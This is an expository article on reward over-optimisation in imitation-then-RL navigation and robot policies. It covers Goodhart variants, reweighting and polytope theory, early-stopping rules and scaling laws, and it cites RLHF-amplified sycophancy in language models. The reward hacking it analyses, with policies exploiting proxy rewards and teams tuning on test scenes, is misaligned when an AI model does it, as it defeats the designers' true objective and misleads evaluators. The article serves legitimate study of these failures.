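# How navigation and robot policies over-optimise rewards beyond their imitation data

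## Imitation, reward finetuning and four causes of a misleading score

In machine learning, reward over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising a score (the proxy reward) after further gains have stopped helping the designers' purpose (the true objective). Many navigation agents and robots first copy recorded demonstrations, then practise by trial and error for a reward. Practice exposes them to over-optimisation because they reach situations that nobody demonstrated, where the reward may encourage the wrong behaviour.

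*PIRLNav* (Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues, 2023) is a clear example of the two-stage recipe. It tr ​ains a simulated robot, in 3D models of indoor spaces, to find an object such as a bed in an unfamiliar house. The robot has a colour camera and a sensor that tracks its position relative to the start. At every step it chooses from a short list of actions: move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees, tilt the camera or stop.

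### From copying to practising for a reward

A policy is the rule that turns what the robot has observed into a probability for each action. To get demonstrations, Ramrakhya and colleagues had people steer the virtual robot through 77,000 searches, about 2,378 hours of human work. Behaviour cloning then treats every recorded moment as a prediction problem: given the observation $o_t$, which action $a_t$ did the person take? Training looks for the policy parameters $\theta$ that minimise

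$$-\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t),$$

summed over demonstrations $i$ and time steps $t$. If the person turned left and the policy gave that action a probability of 0.9, the step adds about 0.1 to the loss; at a probability of 0.1 it adds 2.3. Nothing in the formula refers to beds. It measures agreement with the demonstrator, action by action, and ignores where the actions lead. The product of this stage is the imitation policy.

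In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the robot runs in the training houses and receives a numerical reward for its actions. Training maximises the expected return, $\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. A sparse reward is given only for finding the bed, while a dense reward is also given for progress along the way, such as each metre by which the robot shortens its distance to the nearest bed.

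Dense rewards are easier to learn from than sparse ones, because a robot that moves at random almost never finds a bed and so almost never collects a sparse reward. But dense rewards also build in more assumptions. Ramrakhya and colleagues chose a sparse reward partly because Maksymets and colleagues had shown that the usual dense rewards penalise exploration. A robot that sensibly looks into the kitchen to rule it out may lose reward because it is walking away from the bed. The sparse reward is usable after imitation because the robot already succeeds some of the time.

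Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely if it led to a better result than expected and less likely if it led to a worse one. The expectation comes from a value estimate $V(s_t)$, which a component called the critic learns alongside the policy: the return that the robot should get from its present state $s_t$. If the critic predicted 0.4 and the run earned 0.9, the difference of 0.5 is the advantage $\hat A_t$. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method in *PIRLNav*, maximises

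$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(p_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(p_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right],$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the runs. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, a good action that had a probability of 0.30 earns no extra credit once it passes 0.36. The clipping keeps each update small. It does not tie the robot to the demonstrations, because the comparison is with the latest version of the policy and not with the imitation policy, so many small steps in one direction can still add up to a long journey.

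Cloning produces no critic, so finetuning has to start with a new one. A randomly initialised critic gives poor value estimates, which damage the policy early in finetuning. A critic trained on the demonstrations would give estimates that are too high, because the demonstrations contain only successes. Ramrakhya and colleagues therefore froze the policy, trained the critic alone on the policy's runs, and then phased in updates to both. Starting from 20,000 demonstrations, cloning reached 52.0% success in validation houses, naive finetuning 53.6% and the staged version 61.9%. With all 77,000 demonstrations, finetuning raised success from 64.1% to 70.4%.

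Newer systems follow the same outline. *SimpleVLN* (Hong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) finetunes vision-language models to follow route instructions, first by imitation and then with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. For one four-billion-parameter model, the reward stage raised the success rate in unseen buildings from 65.4% to 73.8% on one benchmark and from 63.4% to 75.1% on another. So this method often works, though over-optimisation can make it go wrong. A KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from the imitation policy, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. Hong and colleagues set its weight to zero, and Ramrakhya and colleagues left it out.

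### Tasks, scores and unseen houses

Finding a bed is an object-goal task, in which the instruction names a category and any bed will do. In a point-goal task, the robot gets coordinates instead. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe both in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, as well as a task whose goal is a kind of room. In instruction-following tasks, known as vision-and-language navigation, the robot also gets instructions in words. According to the survey *Vision-and-Language Navigation* by Gu, Stefani and colleagues (2022), these may be a step-by-step route that the robot must follow strictly, or little more than a description of the target, leaving the robot to work out a path.

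The basic score is the success rate, the share of episodes that end at the goal. The definition of "at the goal" varies considerably. *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022) requires a stop within 0.36 metres of the point. *PIRLNav* allows up to one metre from the object, if the robot could see it by turning. For instruction following, *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives three metres as typical. Success rates on different tasks are therefore not directly comparable.

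Anderson and colleagues also proposed success weighted by path length, or SPL:

$$\mathrm{SPL}=\frac{S_1q_1+\dots+S_Nq_N}{N},\qquad q_i=\min\left(1,\ \frac{l_i}{p_i}\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of episodes, $S_i$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $l_i$ is the length of the shortest path, and $p_i$ is the length of the path the robot took (not the ratio in PPO). A robot that always finds the bed but walks twice as far as necessary scores 0.5. A robot that takes the shortest path in half the episodes and fails in the other half also scores 0.5.

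In *ObjectNav Revisited*, Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020) list further oddities in SPL. A robot that crosses 30 metres and stops just outside the permitted radius gets the same zero as one that never moves, and turning on the spot doesn't lower the score. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) raise a deeper objection in *StopWatch*. They argue that the shortest path is an unfair standard in search tasks, where the robot first has to look for its target, such as a bed. They leave SPL out of their main results.

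Anderson and colleagues insisted that the robot signal when it has finished, so that passing the goal without stopping does not count as success. The oracle success rate drops this condition and counts any episode in which the robot came close enough to the goal at some point. When Liu and colleagues tested a cloned policy on object categories that had never been training goals, it came within 0.25 metres of the goal in 76% of episodes but succeeded in only 52%. When they gave the same policy correct text about which objects were in view and how far away the goal was, success rose to 89%, so the main problem was recognising arrival rather than searching.

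Validation uses houses not used in training, because a robot that has practised for weeks in one house can learn where the bed is. In the 2020 challenge that Batra and colleagues describe, the training, validation and test sets share no scenes. Anderson and colleagues ask researchers to quantify and report any earlier exposure to the test environment.

### What demonstrations can leave out

Coverage means the situations and actions that occur in the demonstrations often enough for the imitation policy to have learned them. A large number of demonstrations does not guarantee good coverage. For example, if a program with a complete map generates the demonstrations by walking straight to the nearest bed, none of them shows how to search, however many there are. The robot has no map, so it cannot do what the program did.

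Demonstrations also omit something subtler, which is how to recover from mistakes. During cloning, the robot sees only the states that follow from the demonstrator's actions, but in use it has to act in states that its own actions lead to. One wrong turn can leave it facing a wardrobe from an angle that no demonstrator had, and its next action is then partly a guess. A common remedy, called DAgger, lets the policy drive and adds expert supervision for the states it reaches. *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026) does this in three rounds of 1,500 runs each. *Joint On-and-Off Policy Learning for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) adds such data before reinforcement learning and continues to imitate it afterwards. But the corrections fit the mistakes of the policy that was driving when researchers collected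 them, and the policy may make different mistakes after reward training changes it.

Demonstration sets also tend to contain only successes, so a critic trained on them would be overconfident. Some behaviour is present but rare. Each recording has a single stop, at its end, and Liu and colleagues attribute much of the trouble with stopping to this scarcity. Rare behaviour can also cause trouble in the reward stage. Ramrakhya and colleagues reviewed 592 failures of their best finetuned robot by hand and found that in 21% of them, the goal was on another floor and the robot did not manage the stairs. They suspect that too few training episodes required climbing stairs.

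### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways that optimising a proxy can break its link with a goal. Their examples come mostly from outside robotics, but each has a counterpart in the search for a bed.

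In **regressional Goodhart**, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting a high proxy value also selects lucky noise. If a team finetunes twenty robots and keeps the one with the best score over a hundred episodes, that robot is probably both good and lucky, and its score will drop on a fresh hundred. Picking the top scorer is still the right choice. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the earlier post that the paper expands, calls this variant the most benign and the hardest to avoid, and points out that a second proxy with independent errors gives an unbiased estimate of the true value. Held-out data provide such a proxy.

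In the **extremal** case, optimisation pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between the reward and the goal no longer holds. For example, a robot might be rewarded for reducing its straight-line distance to a bed. People walk through doors, so in their demonstrations a shorter straight line mostly goes with a shorter walk. A robot trained hard on this reward may end up in the corridor, pressed against the bedroom wall, half a metre from a bed it cannot reach. Anderson and colleagues recommend measuring distance along walkable paths for this reason.

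In the **causal** case, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not bring it about. In recorded searches, short paths may accompany success because the bed happened to be near the start. If the robot is then rewarded for short paths, it can learn to stop early, which does not help it reach the bed. The problem comes from intervening on path length, and selecting short episodes from the recordings would not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same structure in language models, where a learned reward favours long answers because length and quality share a cause.

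**Adversarial.** Another agent with its own goals exploits the proxy. For example, a team that wants to top a public ranking might tune its robot on the houses that the organisers use for testing. It is less clear whether a finetuned policy can itself be the adversary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reserves the term for policies that actively manipulate the proxy, and judges the models in its experiments too weak to do that.

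*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* criticises the classification, finding the adversarial category too broad to be of much use and doubting that Goodhart's observation was about regressional effects. The second criticism seems fair, since choosing an option whose high score is partly luck is a much milder problem than relying on a proxy that no longer tracks its goal.

The extremal variant best fits reward finetuning beyond the demonstrations. Designers usually see a reward work well on ordinary runs, roughly the range that the demonstrations cover, and optimisation then moves the robot out of that range. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up. Manheim and Garrabrant divide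 the extremal variant into model insufficiency and change in regime. In model insufficiency, a reward learned from limited data may be a simplification that is accurate only near those data. In a change in regime, the relationship between reward and goal differs beyond some boundary, as when a simulator's contact physics fails in a collision that no demonstrator caused.

The term "extremal" fits sparse rewards only in part, because a reward of 1 or 0 has no extreme values for a robot to reach. The way the robot earns the reward becomes unusual instead, so "extremal" has to describe the states the robot visits rather than the size of its score.

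El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal. Long tails, in which very large discrepancies are not vanishingly rare, favour the strong form.

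### Four causes of a good training score with poor held-out behaviour

Suppose the finetuned robot scores 90% in its training houses but does badly in new ones. It may have exploited its reward, but at least three other causes would produce the same results.

**The reward may be wrong.** The robot then does whatever increases the reward, as in the bedroom wall example, and this is over-optimisation in the strict sense. Testing in new houses may not reveal this, because if the trick works in every building, the proxy reward stays high in all of them. In that case, only an independent measure of the true objective exposes the problem.

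**The reward may be right, but there may be too few training scenes.** The robot does find beds in training, but by methods that depend on those particular houses. Ramrakhya and colleagues interpret their shortest-path result this way, because finetuning gave high success in training houses and low success in validation. *Goodhart Taxonomy* classifies many cases of overfitting as extremal Goodhart, which is defensible in theory but unhelpful in practice, since adding more houses would fix overfitting but not a wrong reward.

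**Finetuning may have erased an earlier skill.** A robot that practises only in single-storey houses could forget how to climb stairs, even if it had learned to do so from people. This can happen even when the reward has no fault, but reinforcement learning does not always cause it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reviews experiments by Chu and colleagues in which models followed directions through city streets and then had to use left and right instead of compass points. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised finetuning cut it to 1.3%. Lambert also reports a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that forgetting closely tracks the KL divergence between the trained and the initial policy ($R^2$ of 0.96). The book is about language models, so both results are only suggestive for robots.

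**The simulator or the evaluator may be at fault.** A simulator can reward movements that a real building would not permit, such as sliding along walls. An evaluator can also mark a successful run as a failure. In 27% of the failures that Ramrakhya and colleagues examined, the robot had reached an object of the right category that nobody had labelled. Liu and colleagues found that an open-vocabulary benchmark rejected a correct stop at a couch because the annotation read "sofa". They merged 2,408 labels into 540 classes, discarded the 23% of episodes in one validation set that had annotation errors, and rescored several systems under a revised success criterion. On that set, their own system gained 16 percentage points and a rival gained 13. On a six-category benchmark, another system fell from 62.5% to 49.0%, so the official scoring was not always too harsh.

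These causes can occur together. For example, a robot may exploit a dense reward in training, forget how to handle stairs, and then lose more points because a sofa is mislabelled.

"Validation collapse" here means a fall in held-out performance while the training score holds or rises. The phrase describes a curve and is not an established technical term with an agreed cause. Any of the four explanations could account for such a fall, although a fixed labelling error could do so only if the robot's behaviour changed. A train-validation gap, by contrast, is the difference between the two scores at one moment. A robot that scores 90% in training houses and 60% in new ones throughout finetuning has a wide gap but no collapse. If a robot's score in new houses climbs from 60% to 75% and then falls to 68%, its performance has partly collapsed, but a table with only the scores from before and after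 finetuning would show an eight-point gain.

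## Theory of how a flawed reward changes what the policy does

Finetuning on a flawed reward often improves a policy before making it worse. Early in finetuning, a robot that learns to wander less collects more proxy reward and also finds more beds, and the two diverge only later. Several mathematical models explain why. The simplest treats finetuning as a reweighting of what the imitation policy already does.

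### Reweighting the imitation policy

Call one complete run of the robot a trajectory, $\tau$. The imitation policy produces it with probability $\pi_0(\tau)$, and the proxy reward gives it a score $r(\tau)$. Suppose that finetuning looks for the distribution $\pi$ over trajectories that maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\,r(\tau)-\beta\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}.$$

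A large $\beta$ keeps the robot close to the imitation policy (weak optimisation), while a small one lets the reward dominate (strong optimisation). To find the maximum, define

$$\pi_\beta(\tau)=\frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_\tau \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(\tau)=\beta\log(\pi_\beta(\tau)/\pi_0(\tau))+\beta\log Z$. Put this in place of $r$ in the objective, and $\pi_0$ cancels:

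$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi_\beta$ is optimal. It multiplies each trajectory's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If one trajectory scores 0.2 more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 1.5 at $\beta=0.5$ and about 55 at $\beta=0.05$.

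To see what happens to a whole class of outcomes $c$, such as "stops at a sofa", differentiate the logarithm of its probability with respect to $1/\beta$, the strength of optimisation:

$$\frac{d\log p_\beta(c)}{d(1/\beta)}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r].$$

An outcome becomes more common when its mean reward exceeds the robot's current average reward across everything it does. Under weak optimisation, this is the imitation policy's average, so a designer can work out before any training whether an outcome will become more or less common.

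Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived this condition to explain why language models agree more with users' false beliefs after training on human preferences. They also give the exact size of the shift at any strength of optimisation. In the notation used here,

$$p_\beta(c)-p_0(c)=\frac{p_0(c)\,(1-p_0(c))}{Z}\,\left(m_c-m_{\text{other}}\right),$$

where $m_c$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the imitation policy's runs that end in $c$, and $m_{\text{other}}$ is the average over the rest. The factor $p_0(1-p_0)$ is close to zero for anything the imitation policy almost always or almost never does, which limits how far such behaviour can move unless the difference in rewards is large compared with $\beta$.

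### An invented example

In a made-up example, a robot looking for a bed either reaches it, stops at a sofa that looks like a bed, or wanders until time runs out. Under the imitation policy, these outcomes have probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The proxy reward, perhaps a learned model that scores camera images, gives them 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1. The imitation policy's average reward is therefore 0.53, and stopping at the bed or the sofa earns more than that.

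At $\beta=0.5$, the multipliers are $e^{1.6}$, $e^{1.8}$ and $e^{0.2}$, or about 4.95, 6.05 and 1.22. Multiplying them by the original probabilities gives 2.48, 0.61 and 0.49, and dividing each product by their sum, 3.57, gives the second row of the table.

| KL weight $\beta$ | Reaches the bed | Stops at the sofa | Wanders | Mean proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.53 |
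| 0.5 | 69% | 17% | 14% | 0.72 |
| 0.24 | 74% | 23% | 3% | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 60% | under 0.1% | 0.86 |

Success peaks at about 74%, when the mean proxy reward reaches 0.8, which is the score for reaching the bed. Beyond that point, reaching the bed scores below average, so further optimisation makes it rarer. The mean proxy reward rises from each row of the table to the next, so it can't be used to detect the fall in success.

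At $\beta=0.5$, success has risen by 19 points, but false stops have also become much more common, which a team tracking only the success rate would miss. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which tested the reweighting rule on robot arms, points out that both can rise even if the reward does not rank the wrong outcome above the right one. If the sofa scored 0.7 instead of 0.9, it would still be well above the average, and false stops would still grow to 12% at $\beta=0.5$ before shrinking under stronger optimisation.

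Luo and colleagues add that the relevant average depends on what finetuning can change. If finetuning can shift the robot between stopping at the bed and stopping at the sofa but cannot reduce its wandering, false stops at the sofa become more frequent only if the sofa's reward is higher than the bed's, not just higher than the overall average.

Real outcomes of the same kind also vary in score, and strong optimisation depends more on the highest scores than on the means. Suppose instead that 99% of the sofa stops score 0.3 and the other 1%, seen from a flattering angle, score 1.0. The mean for sofa stops is then below average, and at $\beta=0.5$ their share of runs falls from 10% to 6%. At $\beta=0.02$ their share rises to 98%, almost entirely from the high-scoring stops, which were one in a thousand runs at the start. Shapira and colleagues note that a few very high-scoring answers can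 also reverse the direction of change in language models. A check on mean rewards can therefore predict the effect of gentle finetuning correctly but fail for aggressive finetuning with the same reward.

### Policies as points in a polytope

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the rise and fall geometrically. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which is the discounted frequency with which it takes each action in each state:

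$$\eta^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

If we use these frequencies as coordinates, every policy is a point, and its expected return is the sum of each frequency times the corresponding reward. The points that policies can reach form a convex polytope, which is a flat-sided solid. Its corners are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. Its sides exist because frequencies can't be negative, so a robot that has stopped taking an action can't take it any less often.

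The proxy reward and the true objective each correspond to a direction in this space. Karwowski and colleagues measure the difference between the two as the angle between these directions, after removing the parts of the reward that no policy can affect. When the angle is zero, the proxy and the true objective rank all policies identically.

If training always moves in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest, it heads straight along the proxy direction while inside the polytope. The true return also rises if the angle between the proxy and the true objective is below 90 degrees. When the path reaches a side, it turns and follows that side in whichever direction still raises the proxy reward, which may lower the true return. Each later side forces another turn. The proxy reward gained per unit of distance never increases along the path, and Karwowski and colleagues show that this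 makes later turns riskier than earlier ones.

The bed example fits this picture if its three outcomes are three actions in a single decision, which makes the polytope a triangle. Steepest ascent takes probability away from wandering and splits it between bed and sofa in the ratio two to three. When wandering reaches zero, success has risen from 50% to 66%. The only remaining way to raise the proxy reward is to exchange bed for sofa, and success then falls to zero. (Exponential reweighting peaks higher, at 74%, because it multiplies probabilities and so favours the bed's larger initial share.)

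The guarantee of an early improvement applies when the policy starts inside the polytope. A policy cloned from very consistent demonstrators gives many actions almost no probability, so it may start close to a side. If so, the safe stretch could be short.

#### The early-stopping rule

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping before the true return can fall. Let $J_1$ be the proxy return, $M R_1$ the part of the proxy reward that policies can affect, and $\theta$ an upper bound on the angle between proxy and true objective. Training should stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

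$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1})-J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta^{\pi_{i+1}}-\eta^{\pi_i}\rVert}<\sin(\theta)\,\lVert M R_1\rVert.$$

The left side is the slope of the next step, which is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance moved. Once the slope drops below the threshold, the step would worsen at least one objective within the angle $\theta$ of the proxy, possibly the true one.

In the bed example the angle is about 67 degrees, which gives a threshold of 0.57. The slope drops from 0.62 on the way to the side to 0.07 along it, so the rule stops training at the turn, when the success rate is 66%. If the designers had wrongly believed that the angle was at most 5 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.05, and training would have continued until the robot never reached the bed.

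The rule therefore requires a bound on how wrong the reward is, which designers often don't know. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from occasional, hard-to-obtain judgements of the true objective. The rule also needs occupancy measures, which for a robot with a camera would have to be estimated from many runs and would be noisy.

They tested it in small artificial worlds, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random environments of up to 512 states, with randomly drawn pairs of true and proxy rewards. Without the rule, strong optimisation lowered the true return from its peak in 19.3% of experiments. That figure depends on how they drew the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often designed rewards fail. The rule prevented every such fall, but the average loss of true reward from using it ranged from about 10% in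 the random environments to about 44% in a task of walking beside a cliff. The loss arises because the rule guards against every objective within the angle, including many for which further training would have helped. In the random environments the median loss was close to zero, so a minority of runs accounted for most of the loss there.

### Over-optimisation curves in language models

The best-known measurements of the rise and fall come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. They replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model and trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score, which stood in for the true objective. As in robot finetuning, the language models had first imitated human demonstrations.

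They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and is back at its starting value at $d=a/b$, so a policy has lost all its gains at four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning the corresponding factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4. The team settled on the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then confirmed it at up to 60,000, which makes it a real prediction and not only a fit. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at the start and probably doesn't hold there.

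Larger proxy models allowed more optimisation before the gold score began to fall. Policy size mattered less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at nearly the same KL divergence, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for a similar improvement, so the same divergence from the imitation policy corresponds to different amounts of improvement under the two methods. A KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

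Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in the gold score mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, because regressional effects from independent, normally distributed noise would make the gold score lag behind the proxy but never fall.

They found no clean law for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a reward model learns from $M$ comparisons and the policy may depart from its starting point by a KL divergence of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

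$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}.$$

The smaller of the two sets the limit. Drift beyond about $\log M$ isn't supported by the data and risks over-optimisation, and ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and their formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score. But $\log M$ without the square root fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. They also optimised only by best-of-$n$ and by applying the exponential reweighting directly to sampled answers, leaving tests with trained policies to future work. The result supports the idea that how far a policy can safely drift depends on the data used to train the reward, but it doesn't give a number a robotics team could use.

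### Reward errors that do no harm

A reward compresses many criteria into one number, so very different behaviours can receive the same score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, treat this compression as a main source of exploitable errors. But some reward errors have no effect on training, and a few improve it.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, reach this conclusion by following the path of policy-gradient training, whereas the reweighting formula gives only its destination. In their simplest setting, each possible output $y$ has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. During training, the logit changes at the rate

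$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y)-V\bigr),$$

where $V$ is the policy's current average reward. An output therefore gains ground quickly only if it is already fairly likely and scores above average.

An error in a bad output's score therefore does little harm if the score is still below average. In the bed example, giving wandering 0.3 instead of 0.1 changes little. But if reaching the bed, the best output, mistakenly scored below average, training would suppress the behaviour the designers want.

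Errors on outputs that the imitation policy almost never produces are also harmless, at least for a time. Shang and colleagues prove that a rare error has little effect over a fixed training period, but the rarity they require grows exponentially with the length of that period. The flattering camera angle took over from one run in a thousand because that example used the reweighting formula at a very small $\beta$, which describes where training would end if it continued far enough.

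Reward errors can help when they undervalue mediocre outcomes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a robot reaches the bed in 2% of runs and stops in the bedroom doorway in 40%, and that accurate rewards would be 1 for the bed, 0.8 for the doorway and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.34. The doorway's logit grows at $0.4\times0.46$, or 0.184, and the bed's at $0.02\times0.66$, or 0.013. Training therefore first produces a robot that nearly always stops in the doorway, which leaves very few runs that reach the bed to learn from. If the reward wrongly gives the doorway 0, the bed is the only outcome with an above-average reward, so its probability starts to rise immediately. Shang and colleagues prove that the training time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start.

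The same mechanism can also stall training when a bad but common outcome gets a middling score. This harm is less obvious because it can occur even when the best outcome still scores highest and the reward doesn't look exploitable.

In experiments with language models, Shang and colleagues asked for answers that satisfied two constraints. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while a reward given only for satisfying both could teach both. In other cases, partial credit worked and the stricter reward failed. Shang and colleagues did not test robots, but dense navigation rewards are also a form of partial credit. By this reasoning, imitation should make these rewards less dangerous as well as less necessary, because full success is no longer rare after it.

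They also used the theory to improve a standard test of reward models, which counts how often a model ranks the better of several answers first. Their version ignores ranking mistakes when the worse answers score below the policy's average. It usually predicted the results of training better than the standard test did, but its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so knowing which errors are harmless in principle is not yet enough to choose a good reward.

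### What the models assume away

The most serious omission in the reweighting formula is new behaviour. The formula multiplies existing probabilities, so a trajectory that the imitation policy never produces keeps a probability of zero however well it scores. Very rare trajectories also stay improbable. Suppose a trick needs an odd action at each of 50 steps, and the imitation policy takes that action with probability 0.1 each time. The complete trick has a probability of $10^{-50}$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.05$, reweighting can multiply this by at most $e^{20}$, about 485 million, which leaves it negligible.

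Training without a KL penalty has no such ceiling. If partial versions of the trick already earn some reward, updates can make the odd action more likely at every step. Twelve increases of 20% raise that action's probability from 0.1 to about 0.9, and the complete trick then occurs in roughly one run in 300. A neural network also shares its parameters across situations, so an update in one corridor can change what the robot does in a kitchen. For these reasons, Luo and colleagues call the reweighting only a first-order description of full finetuning.

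Without a KL penalty, as in *PIRLNav* and *SimpleVLN*, $\beta$ is zero, and the formula puts all the probability on the highest-scoring trajectories that the imitation policy could produce. Actual training stops long before that, so Luo and colleagues choose the $\beta$ at which reweighting would give the same gain in reward as training did.

The formula also assumes the robot can choose whole trajectories, when it can choose only its actions. If a wheel sometimes slips, reweighting would make lucky runs without slipping more common, which no policy can do. Language models mostly avoid this problem because they generate every word of their output.

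The polytope includes every possible policy, so it covers all new behaviour. But the analysis based on it assumes a finite list of states and an optimiser that can move freely among policies, and neither assumption holds for a neural network that acts on camera images. The proofs by Shang and colleagues assume a single task, a simple kind of policy and exact knowledge of the gradient.

These models explain how the true objective can fall while the proxy reward rises in the same houses. In the bed example, the robot stops at sofas in the houses where it trained. None of the models distinguishes training houses from new ones, so a fall in success that appeared only in unfamiliar houses would need a further explanation.

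## Theory of what staying close to the imitation policy guarantees

If a reward works well only on runs like those in the demonstrations, designers can try to keep the finetuned robot close to such runs. How much protection this gives depends on whether they measure closeness by single actions, whole runs or the places the robot visits, and on how faithfully the imitation policy copies the people it learned from.

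### Compounding error in behaviour cloning

A cloned policy can be accurate step by step and still end up far from its demonstrators. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published the standard analysis in 2010. Suppose that in the states a demonstrator visits, the clone picks a different action with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, and that each step of a run costs between 0 and 1. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is then at most $\epsilon$. Up to that point, the robot has seen only demonstrated states. Afterwards it may be somewhere no demonstrator went, and in the worst case it pays the full cost for all the remaining steps. For a run of $T$ steps, the clone's expected cost $C$ therefore exceeds the demonstrator's by

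$$C_{\text{clone}}-C_{\text{demo}}\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon\,(T-t+1)=\epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\ \le\ \epsilon T^2.$$

With one mistake per thousand steps, the middle expression allows about 125 wasted steps in a run of 500 and about 500 in a run of 1,000, so doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples the wasted steps allowed.

In most houses, mistakes do less harm than this because a robot that takes a wrong turn can usually turn round. If the training data also cover the states that follow a mistake, so that the error rate stays at $\epsilon$, and every mistake can be undone within $u$ steps, the robot wastes at most about $uT\epsilon$ steps. With $u = 20$, the bound for a 500-step run is about 10 wasted steps instead of 125, which is the reason to collect corrections with DAgger.

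During reward finetuning, the robot reaches the states that follow its own mistakes, so it can learn to recover from them. But the demonstrations don't show what to do in those states, so what the robot learns there depends almost entirely on the reward.

### How a small penalty per step permits a large change

The probability of a run is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the building's responses. The responses follow the same rules under both policies, so they cancel when we compare the finetuned policy $\pi$ with the imitation policy $\pi_0$. What remains is a sum over steps:

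$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\tau)\,\|\,\pi_0(\tau)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right].$$

If a policy's KL divergence from the imitation policy averages 0.01 nats per step (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), it adds up to 5 nats over 500 steps. Suppose the imitation policy produces some event with probability $p_0$. A policy that keeps only the runs containing this event, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of $\log(1/p_0)$ from the imitation policy. This equals 5 nats when $p_0$ is $e^{-5}$, or about 1 in 148. So a divergence of only 0.01 nats per step is enough to make an event nearly certain when the imitation policy produces it once in 148 runs.

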